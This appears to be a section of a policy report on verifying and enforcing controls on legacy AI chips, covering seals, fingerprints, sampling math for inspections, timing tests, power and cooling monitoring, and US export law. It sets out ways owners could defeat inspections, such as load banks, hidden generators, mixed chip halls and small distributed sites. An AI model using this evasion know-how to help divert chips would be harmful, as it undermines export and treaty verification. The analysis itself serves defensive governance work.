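| Serial number | Already present | It stays with the part, so the register must record every swap |
| Adhesive label or switch on the server case | Yes, within minutes | The technician breaks the label or trips the switch |
| Sealed enclosure around the GPUs | Yes, with the server switched off | Any GPU repair breaks the seal |
| Surface fingerprint | Yes, after an inspector records it | Cleaning or a new heat sink may change it |
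| Silicon fingerprint measured by a test | Perhaps, if the readings prove stable | New cooling or firmware may shift the readings |
| Silicon fingerprint circuit | No, the manufacturer must design it in | It survives unless the chip is replaced |

Serial numbers are useful for keeping records but nearly useless against cheating. Anyone can print a label, and a dishonest owner can make software report a false number. Johnston and colleagues described relying on serial numbers to prevent cheating as confusing inventory with security. In their tests, radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which many firms use to track equipment, were easy to counterfeit or move to another object unnoticed. An authority should still record every number, because honest mistakes will show up as mismatches.

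**Tamper-evident enclosures** are a form of seal and share their weaknesses. The cheapest kinds, warranty stickers and switches that log when someone opens the case, are already common on servers. Johnston and Warner rated adhesive labels and mechanical tamper switches as about equal to no tamper detection. A better enclosure would surround the GPU board with a continuous barrier and an anti-evidence seal, while leaving room for airflow or coolant pipes. Eight GPUs in one server can produce several kilowatts of heat, so the server's manufacturer would have to approve the design.

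Repairs would break many of these seals. At the 5–9% annual loss assumed earlier, and if chips fail independently, 34–53% of eight-chip servers would have at least one GPU failure in a year. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers, so technicians would open 4,200 to 6,600 of them annually. Sealing a whole rack of 72 GPUs would be worse, because about 98% of racks would have a failure each year even at the lower rate. The enclosure should therefore be as small as possible and leave out power supplies, fans and disks, so that technicians can replace them without opening it.

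Breaking a seal ends what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of an item since they last checked it. Georgia Tech uses the example of North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Outsiders now have to judge its programme from satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. Knowledge of a repaired server is much easier to re-establish, since an inspector can identify its chips again and fit a new seal. Based on the figures above, monthly visits would leave about 2% of servers unsealed at any time.

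Alternatively, the owner's staff could reseal the server. A Sandia project, *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), considered this approach for Sweden's planned store for spent nuclear fuel. Staff there would need to fit and remove seals roughly every day for decades, and sending inspectors each time would heavily burden the IAEA. For chips, the owner's technicians could reseal a server on camera and keep the old seal and the failed GPU for the next inspector. The authority should trust that seal less than one fitted by its own staff.

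**Surface fingerprints** come from irregularities that are hard to reproduce, such as the texture of a circuit board or a solder joint. The nearest nuclear precedent is a proposal by DeVolpi of Argonne to identify surfaces, joints and welds by electron microscope or, more cheaply, by taking a plastic cast. An inspector could photograph a small area of a chip under magnification and compare that image with a new one at each visit.

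A patch in the middle of the board identifies the board but not the processor. The top of the processor package usually sits under a heat sink and thermal paste, so reading it means taking the server apart. The best area to read is probably the edge where the package meets the board, because moving the processor would disturb it. Even there, dust, heat and cleaning would alter the surface over the years, and the authority would need trials to learn how much change to accept.

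**Silicon fingerprints** use the tiny differences between chips of the same design. Some security chips have a circuit, called a physical unclonable function, that turns these differences into a number unique to the chip. Owners cannot add this circuit to an H100. Where it exists, it usually generates or protects a secret key, and an elliptic-curve key made this way would be as breakable as any other.

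An authority could instead measure differences that existing chips already have, such as their exact speed or power draw at a given setting. But if the owner's server reports the results, the owner can record a chip's readings before selling it and replay them later. The readings are more reliable when an inspector takes them on the authority's own equipment, which means removing the GPU from service. But an inspector with the chip on a bench can have it sign a challenge, as in the procedure for witnessed destruction, so a silicon fingerprint would add little for working chips.

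Surface fingerprints and sealed enclosures are the two methods worth testing for legacy chips. Fitting both to every server at once would mean switching off the whole fleet, so the authority should record a fingerprint whenever an owner installs, repairs or resells a GPU. It should start before the cut-off date. While attestation still works, an inspector can link the fingerprint to the right device key by challenging the chip in its own server. Once attestation is broken, the inspector would have to take the chip out to do this.

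## Inspecting sites: samples, staff and cost

A seal or surface fingerprint is useful only if an inspector checks it, and checking 10,000 legacy chips in a data centre would take a team months. Inspectors can instead check a random sample and calculate how likely they are to miss a fraud of a given size.

### One visit, step by step

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a precedent for on-site inspections that starts with a tour, followed by a detailed plan, physical checks and a review of records. For legacy chips, the owner should hand over the records first, so that nobody can rewrite them to fit what the inspectors find. A visit could run as follows:

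1. *Declaration.* The owner sends the authority a list of every legacy chip at the site, with its serial number, public key and server. The list also names chips that have failed or left since the last visit. Once the authority announces a visit, the owner can no longer change the list.
2. *Random selection.* After they arrive, the inspectors draw chips from the list at random.
3. *Identity check.* Technicians disconnect the server that holds a selected chip from the network. The inspectors compare the chip's serial number and surface fingerprint with the register, then start the server from their own drive and have the chip sign a challenge. With the network cable out, a computer elsewhere cannot sign for it.
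4. *Functional test.* The chip runs a demanding task for a minute or so. This shows that it works and is the declared model, not a dead or cheaper chip with a copied label.
5. *Reconciliation.* The inspectors compare their results with the register, shipping papers, repair logs and the previous visit. The owner has to document the reason for any mismatch.

The owner's best chance to cheat comes between steps 2 and 3, when staff know which chips the inspectors want and could replace a missing one with a chip from another room. The identity check should catch this, because the substitute has a different key and fingerprint. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also suggests posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings to check whatever leaves. To counter claims that a requested chip was shipped out the day before, it proposes that chips stay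 at a site for a set period after they arrive.

A timing test might make step 3 faster. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each processing unit on a GPU takes to read from different parts of memory. The map of these times barely changed on one GPU during six hours at full load, and it distinguished that GPU from another of the same generation without error. But the two were different products, and the evidence that two GPUs of the same model can be told apart comes from earlier work. Telling apart the H100s in a single hall would be harder, so an authority would need to test several hundred of them repeatedly over months. As with other silicon fingerprints, inspectors would have to take the readings themselves.

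Small owners could send chips to the inspectors instead. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US government pick chips at random every two weeks and have owners post them to one of 30 American commercial offices abroad, with a deadline too short for chips to arrive from China or Russia. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. This works for an owner with a handful of servers, but few large operators would want to post hundreds of GPUs.

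### How many chips to check

Suppose a site declares *N* chips, *D* of them are missing, and the inspectors check *n*. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all *D* stay out is therefore about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. If the authority accepts a chance *b* of missing the fraud, it can set this expression equal to *b* and solve for *n*:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*D*))

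If 100 of 10,000 declared chips are missing and *b* is 5%, *b*^(1/*D*) is 0.05^0.01, or about 0.9705. The inspectors need to check 10,000 × (1 − 0.9705), or about 295 chips. If only 10 are missing, they need to check almost 2,600.

The table shows how much work this takes if the chips are in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. The figures are based on two inspectors spending an hour on each server and working eight-hour days.

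| Chips missing from 10,000 | Chips to check | Servers to open | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| 100 | 295 | 266 | 67 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 1,136 | 284 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 1,250 | 313 |

A sample of 295 chips is only 3% of the fleet, but it is spread across 21% of the servers. Inspectors could check all eight chips in every server they open. This would help if the owner had taken one chip from each of many servers, but not if the owner had removed whole servers, as a careful cheat would.

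The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every missing or substituted chip they sample. If they spot only 80% of them, they need to check about 370 chips instead of 295. One unexplained gap in a sample of 295 suggests that about 34 chips are missing from the whole site, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 160, so the inspectors should draw a second, larger sample.

The right value of *D* depends on what the authority wants to prevent. A treaty body worried about frontier training cares about thousands of chips, wherever a party took them from. It should sample the party's whole stock, because the party could take 100 chips from each of 100 sites. If 10,000 chips were missing from a national stock of a million, about 300 checks across the country would be enough, whereas checking 295 chips at each of the 100 sites would take 29,500 checks.

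An export authority usually cares about smaller losses, which take far more checks to detect. The CNAS paper says that smuggling to China should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, but its inspections are designed to detect a loss of 10,000. Detecting that loss from a stock of one million with 90% confidence takes 229 checks every six months. By the same method, detecting a loss of 100 would take about 22,800 checks every six months, or some 45,000 a year, which exceeds the programme's planned capacity of 30,000. Random checks alone can't stop smuggling on that scale. The authority would have to concentrate on risky buyers, as CNAS also recommends, and check large, trusted cloud companies less often.

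### Timing the whole fleet at once

Inspectors can use a timed task to test every chip at once without using device keys or opening servers. They give each declared chip a different problem at the same moment and set a deadline that only the declared number of real chips could meet.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried several such problems on NVIDIA GPUs. One requires the chip to multiply two square tables of numbers, each with 32,768 rows. This is the kind of arithmetic that AI chips are built for, and it takes about 70 trillion operations. The inspector can check the answer with a shortcut:

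1. Pick a random list of numbers, one for each column.
2. Multiply the chip's answer by the list.
3. Multiply the second table by the list, then multiply the first table by the result.
4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3, which must match if the chip's answer is correct.

A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round of checking, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Five rounds take less than a thousandth of the work of the multiplication, so an inspector could run twenty, which would cut the chance to at most about one in a million.

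A speed test can fail to reveal missing chips because the remaining ones can share their work. If 100 of 10,000 chips are gone, the other 9,900 need only about 1% longer, so a test that should take 60 seconds takes 60.6. Ordinary differences in temperature and clock speed could hide that delay. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss cheating.

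In their second approach, the verifier fills most of a chip's memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments asks for a result the chip can compute quickly only if the data is still there. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of this data, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory. The chip could do other work between these requests, though with much less memory available.

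An operator could still hide missing chips by storing their test data on the others. The common server version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 60 gigabytes of test data leaves 20 spare. The remaining chips would have room for all the data with up to a quarter of the fleet missing, although they would need extra time to answer for the missing chips. To detect a 1% loss from memory alone, the test data would have to fill 99% of every chip's memory, so customers' work would have to stop during the test.

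Chips borrowed from another site are a harder problem, because a remote test cannot exclude them. Monfared and colleagues' test can identify the model of GPU that replies but not the individual GPU, and they accept that an identical one elsewhere could do the work. The challenge and the reply can both be very short, so sending them to a data centre 1,000 km away and back adds only about 10 milliseconds to a test that lasts seconds. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the site's outside links and handing over the challenges in person, but at a cloud company this would cut off customers for several minutes.

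Distance also rules out the most precise timing test. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for NVIDIA's A100 that uses almost all of the chip's computing power while it checks its own code. The program normally takes 0.4941 seconds. Adding one instruction to its main loop raised that to 0.4977 seconds, a difference that a processor in the same machine can detect. Over the internet, normal variations in delay could hide those 3.6 milliseconds. An inspector could plug a small computer into the server and run the test locally, which would be especially useful for A100s because they have no device keys.

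### Inspectors and budgets

In the United States, this work would fall mainly to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. According to CNAS, BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all kinds of controlled products. On these visits, officers check whether buyers are genuine and goods are where they should be. The department's inspector general reported in June that officers do post-shipment checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026).

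BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the agency's fiscal 2027 budget request would raise the number from 25 to more than 65. The request to Congress is for $450 million in total, up from $235 million in 2026.

Suppose the authority wants to visit 100 sites a year, each with 10,000 legacy chips, and be able to detect 100 missing chips at any of them. At 67 inspector-days per visit, it needs 6,700 inspector-days a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year on site, that takes 67 inspectors, about as many officers as BIS hopes to have abroad for all products. CNAS estimated the full cost of an employee at $300,000 a year, which gives a total of $20 million a year. BIS's request includes $151.9 million for 290 new agents and the additional officers, or about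 $460,000 per post, which would raise the total to $31 million a year.

CNAS's programme would cost only $11 million a year for 500 checks, because staff would spend under ten minutes on each chip that arrives by post. Most of the budget would pay for 33 employees, and each additional check would cost about $200.

Staff also have to act on what they find. Another Commerce OIG (2026) audit, published in May, found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks. Its specialists did not always open an investigative lead when a check went badly, or complete enforcement action when a check could not verify the goods. More inspectors would add little if nobody followed up on the gaps they reported. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan. An authority with a cut-off date at the end of 2031 would need one.

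Nuclear safeguards work on a larger scale. The IAEA made about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. Verifying the full inventory of a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or 70 to 140 inspector-days. The data-centre visit, at 67 inspector-days, would fall slightly below that range. New START's limit of 18 inspections a year for each side is a less useful guide for chips, because its inspectors checked a small number of large missiles and satellites could watch the launchers between visits.

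*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) estimates that policing large training runs across ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, assuming each can check at least 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. At 1,000 chips a year, one inspector would need about 65 working days to check 295 chips, which is close to the figure in the table.

### What hosts will object to

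Data-centre owners will worry that inspectors could see customers' data, AI models or the layout of a hall. The inspection described above requires access to neither the data nor the models, so staff can stop the customer's work and remove the storage drives before inspectors touch a server. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests moving servers to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the hall. The authority would need to seal each server for the journey to prevent the owner from swapping chips on the way.

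Owners might also fear that the inspectors' test program will leave spyware behind. The authority should publish the program's source code and let the owner reinstall the server's software and firmware afterwards.

A site's location may itself be sensitive. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their civil nuclear facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But Baker acknowledges that governments currently treat AI security as a lower priority than nuclear weapons. They may therefore accept less intrusion.

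Taking 266 servers out of service for an hour each loses about 2,100 of the 88 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips provide in a year. The loss is larger when a single training run uses the whole hall, because removing one server can halt all the others. Operators already deal with such interruptions, since GPU faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training about four times a day. Inspectors could take the servers in ten batches, which would add ten interruptions.

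CNAS argues that inspections would be only a slight burden because data centres already replace 10 to 100 times as many failed GPUs as inspectors would remove. That is true at its sampling rate of one chip in 2,000. But if inspectors took 295 of 10,000 chips, they would remove a third to more than half as many as the 500 to 900 that fail each year, so the authority should bring spare chips.

**Refusal.** An owner may keep inspectors out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a regime can presume that a refusal hides a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does, and can also make refusal itself a breach. The United States already punishes evasion. Evading end-use checks was among the reasons for a batch of 26 additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties, according to Export Compliance Daily. Some delays are genuine,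 for example after a fire, so the rules could allow one postponement of a few days if cameras controlled by the authority watch the doors in the meantime.

A presumption of guilt matters only if the authority can act on it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a way for NVIDIA to sell H200s to China. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, so these are probably legacy chips. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that some researchers estimate the policy would allow sales of almost a million. Tang and Tran expect the licence conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are in China, where American leverage is limited. Washington could refuse further sales if inspectors were turned away, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

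At the largest sites, the authority could avoid arguments over each visit by stationing inspectors permanently. American meat plants already work this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the plants cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Two resident inspectors would work about 440 inspector-days a year in total, compared with 67 for the annual visit. That would be excessive for a site with 10,000 chips but reasonable for one with 100,000, where the inspectors could also check chips as technicians repair or replace them.

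## Monitoring whole facilities

Inspectors can't be stationed at every site, and they can't visit undeclared ones. Facility-level monitoring fills some of that gap by estimating a site's computing from its electricity use, cooling, construction or network traffic. These estimates don't rely on attestation from the chips, so forged keys don't affect them.

### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips a site can run is at most its power supply divided by *w*, the power each installed chip needs. If each legacy chip needs 1.4 kW, including servers and cooling, as assumed earlier, a 50 MW site can run at most 50,000 / 1.4, or about 36,000 chips.

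If the power estimate is off by 10%, the chip count is off by about 3,600. An authority would notice if a hall declared as full were half empty, or if a site drew enough power for 20,000 undeclared chips, but it wouldn't notice the sale of 1,000 chips.

Smuggling cases fall both above and below that threshold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, many of them still unproven allegations, ranging from six chips to about 80,000. Seven involved fewer than 3,600 chips, but the other five account for about 95% of the chips.

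The biggest cases also suggest an inexpensive way to use the method. US prosecutors say that the front company in the largest one bought servers it had no capacity to store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Comparing the company's purchases with its buildings' power supply would have exposed this, even with a large error. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 were mostly Blackwell chips needing about 2.1 kW each, they would draw about 100 MW, far more than metering error could account for.

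The choice of *w*, the assumed power per chip, can matter more than the accuracy of the meter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round figure of 1 kW per H100, which would put 50,000 chips in the 50 MW site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the servers and network in a Blackwell rack, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts whole-site power at about 1.3 times that of the computing equipment. Applied to a 700-watt H100, those factors give 1.58 kW per chip, or about 32,000 chips. An authority should therefore measure the power of a few servers at each site during an inspection instead of relying on a general figure.

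| Evidence | What it measures | Who must agree | How an owner could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Power drawn from the grid | The utility or the state | Run heaters in place of chips, or generate power on site |
| Images of cooling equipment | The most heat the site can remove | Nobody for satellites; the state for aircraft | Install spare units, or hide units indoors |
| Thermal images | Heat leaving the site | Nobody for satellites; the state for aircraft | Run heaters, or release heat underground or into water |
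| Permits, plans and supplier records | The capacity the builder intended | Nobody if the records are public; otherwise the state or the companies | Depart from the plans, or describe the building as something else |
| Network traffic | Data entering and leaving | The network operator, unless an intelligence agency intercepts it | Encrypt the traffic and add decoys |

### Electricity meters

Utilities usually bill large customers from meters that are accurate to within about 0.5%. At a 50 MW site that is 250 kW, enough to power about 180 chips. Most of the error in estimating the number of chips comes from converting power into chips. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, and cooling takes more power on a hot day, so a monthly bill reflects how heavily the site was used, not how many chips it holds. The peak reading while every declared chip runs at full load is a better guide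 to the number of chips.

An owner could fake the load cheaply. Selling 3,600 chips from the 50 MW site would cut its peak demand by about 5 MW, which the owner could replace with load banks, the heaters that engineers use to test electrical systems. Running them all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $4.4 million, while the chips would sell for about $72 million at $20,000 each. Load banks can't do the missing chips' computing, though, so if the authority reads the meter during the timed test of the whole fleet described in the previous section, the remaining 90% of the chips would take about 11% longer to finish.

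A meter at the grid connection also misses power that the site generates itself. Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Data Center Load Reductions*. Grid operators have seen data centres suddenly cut their demand by hundreds or thousands of megawatts, and they can't always tell from readings at the connection whether the computing stopped or the site switched to its backup supply. In those cases, the team adds data about the site's workload to estimate how much of the site stayed connected.

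The worrying case for a chip authority is a site that draws its declared 50 MW from the grid and runs extra chips on its own generators. Undeclared generation is a realistic possibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where officials had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The authority would need to meter on-site generators too, or check fuel deliveries. Under a treaty, the inspected state may own the utility, so the inspectorate should fit its own meters.

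### Cooling seen from above

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Epoch AI uses this to estimate the size of AI data centres:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, ideally with pixels of 30 cm or less, and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans.
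3. Multiplying by the number of units and dividing by an overhead gives the power of the computing equipment.
4. Multiplying that by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for others, gives the peak power of the whole site.

One building at Google's Omaha data centre has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their capacity was 210.5 MW, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit.

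The model was nearly exact for the only two sites whose cooling capacity Epoch AI knew. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model gave 77% to 118% of that figure. Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data, so these results probably overstate its accuracy. Epoch AI's wider analysis suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 50 MW, the true value could therefore easily be 36 MW or 70 MW, equivalent to 26,000 or 50,000 legacy chips.

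The worst errors come from misreading the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size. Standard Amazon data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious outside fans, so the model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

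Combining sources helps estimate a facility's power. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on power reports, chips and cooling. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Cooling equipment indicates a site's capacity, but an authority also needs to know whether the site is operating. Epoch AI judged one building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia to be operating partly because moving fans had left coloured streaks in a satellite image. Thermal cameras offer more direct evidence. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. SatVu, which sells thermal imagery, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images, with 3.5-metre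 pixels, show when a site goes live. However, the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centres among the subjects that still need research.

Drones get closer, but they need permission to fly. SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* describes a thermal flight over a Microsoft site in Virginia that showed builders still at work 18 days after the listed start-up date.

### Construction records and network traffic

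American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the permits list the number and size of the generators. Owners often buy enough backup to cover the site's peak demand, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's power capacity. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites, where backup can be much smaller than peak demand. Plans also change, and many countries publish no permits.

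Satellite images are useful for checking builders' claims. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW Ajman site were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the builder intends to install.

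A treaty could include checks other than images. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, which for a data centre would mean looking for hidden rooms, and using the records of companies that supply specialised parts. Both would work best before construction ends, when it is easy to question, for example, why a supplier is delivering cooling for 80 MW to a site declared at 50 MW.

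Network traffic is the weakest of these methods for counting chips. Most traffic in a training run stays inside the building, where an outside observer can't see it, and there is no published error figure for estimating the number of chips from outside traffic. Cloud companies can see more because, as Ansari notes, they already record bandwidth, power and chip-hours for billing. But each company sees only its own customers, and software that recognises AI training becomes less accurate when an operator spreads the work across several providers. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so neither network traffic nor power use can yet serve as proof of a violation.

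### Finding undeclared sites

An authority can only meter sites it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate to 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres, and large cooling systems are rare on small buildings in the United States, where 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW one fits in a 12-metre container.

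The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from a classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis can't show the smallest site that intelligence agencies could find.

Electricity records have the same problem. A data centre's demand stays almost flat day and night, but so does a cryptocurrency mine's or a cold store's. Worldwide, there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but a 100 kW site is one among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

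The 3,600 legacy chips that an operator could remove from a 50 MW site within the margin of error would need only about 5 MW elsewhere, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. The new owner could also split them across several sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has proposed a treaty to halt risky AI development, considers an operator who trains a model across tens of thousands of small sites in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI expects that an inspector who found one such site would have difficulty tracing the rest, because the operator could use private networks, shape its bandwidth and send misleading traffic. MIRI relies more on whistleblowers and on tracking most chips from the start.

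Larger sites are also hard to rule out if they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten can't exclude hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip site on the seabed is technically possible but a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives. Few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so the best chance of detecting such a site is during construction. An underground site with its own power would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the digging as mining.

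Chip records limit how much could be hidden. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's database of sites covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026 (range 30% to 79%). With some exceptions, it includes only data centres that opened in 2024 or later. Many legacy chips are in older halls, which an authority would have to survey itself.

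### Old and new chips in one building

A facility's power is a poor guide to its computing capacity when chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of computing equipment, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page gives 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt, for a facility with four models of Google's own chips. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects Omaha's power to grow by two-thirds and its computing capacity to grow 4.5-fold.

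An owner could exploit such a mixture. Suppose a building holds 20,000 legacy chips, which need 28 MW, and 10,000 new chips at 2.1 kW each, which need 21 MW. The owner ships 3,000 legacy chips abroad and installs 2,000 undeclared new ones. Each change shifts the load by 4.2 MW, so the meter reads 49 MW before and after. If a new chip has twice the performance of a legacy chip, the building ends up with more computing power than before.

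Even if the owner declares every new chip, the authority has to subtract the new chips' power from the total. A 10% error on 49 MW is 4.9 MW, the power used by 3,500 of the 20,000 legacy chips. If the legacy chips have their own hall and meter, a 10% error is 2.8 MW, or 2,000 chips. Splitting them into ten halls of 2,000, each with its own meter, would reduce the error to 200 chips per hall. The authority could then detect the removal of 500 chips from one hall, so a thief trying to avoid detection would have to take a few from every hall.

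Hall meters usually leave out cooling equipment that the whole building shares. Using Epoch AI's factor of 1.3 to exclude that equipment would lower the figure for each legacy chip from 1.4 kW to about 1.1 kW. The authority should fit and seal these meters itself, since the owner controls everything between the substation and the racks.

Keeping newer chips apart from older ones need not be expensive, since many older halls can't cool the newest racks and owners often have to put new chips elsewhere anyway. A licence could require owners to give notice before installing newer chips in an older hall, and inspectors could then spot an unannounced rack at a glance.

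### Totals without identities

Facility-level monitoring can replace attestation for estimating fleet totals, and it can also find large undeclared sites, which attestation can't. If errors are independent between sites, the percentage error in the total shrinks as the number of sites grows. Across 100 sites of 36,000 chips each, errors of 10% per site would shrink to about 1% of the total, or 36,000 chips out of 3.6 million. A mistake in *w* would affect every site in the same direction and wouldn't average out, which is another reason to measure *w* on site.

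Monitoring a whole facility can't confirm the identity or location of any individual chip. If an owner swapped 1,000 licensed H100s for 1,000 smuggled ones, the power draw, heat output and cooling equipment would stay the same. Meter readings therefore shouldn't count as proof that the chips on a site's list are there, and an export authority would still need inspectors to find a few hundred diverted chips. The authority can use the readings to decide where to send inspectors first, such as a legacy hall whose peak demand has fallen by 10% since the last visit without any report of failed or retired chips.

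## Enforcing the rules on chips already sold

An inspector can follow up a suspicious meter reading only if the chip's owner is required to allow an inspection. The authority can add this requirement to new export licences. But most legacy chips will already be abroad when their signatures are no longer accepted, and the manufacturer will have sold many of them without conditions.

### How far American law follows a chip

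Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the owner of a chip that has already been exported may need a licence to send it on to another country (a re-export), or to change its user or its use within one foreign country (an in-country transfer). Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that advanced chips already needed a licence at each of these steps if they were going to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to National Law Review, the rules still apply if the chip is put into a foreign-made server.

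The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule extended this control in two ways that matter for legacy chips. The licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries with a higher risk of diversion covers sales within each country as well as shipments to it, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also counts a change of use as a transfer, so it applies to installed chips when a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this binds whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them.

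| What the owner of an H100 abroad does | Does US law require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Sends it to China | Yes |
| Sells it to another Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Sells it to another German company in Germany | Usually not |
| Starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Keeps it, uses it as before and ignores the authority's challenges | No, unless a licence condition requires answers |

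The last row shows the gap in enforcement. When a chip enters the unverified tier at the cut-off, its user and use stay the same. An H100 that a Malaysian company bought for its own use in 2024 generally needed no licence, so it carries no licence conditions. The authority can first set terms when the owner wants to sell the chip.

Chips sold under a licence are easier to regulate. According to Tang and Tran, companies licensed to sell H200s to China must document downstream users, restrict resale and re-export, and disclose who will use the chips remotely. Commerce could add a duty to admit inspectors. Commerce also requires these chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, so that the United States can collect a 25% tariff. The laboratory could record each chip's public key and surface fingerprint. This wouldn't make audits in China easier to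 arrange, but inspectors who did get in could check the chips against those records.

Another route is validated end-user authorisation, which lets an approved foreign company receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a version for data centres that required applicants to show that chips had not left the intended country and named timed location checks as one way to do so. The November rule abolished the data-centre programme but kept the general one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. If Commerce made access for inspectors a condition of keeping such approval, the condition could cover chips the company already had.

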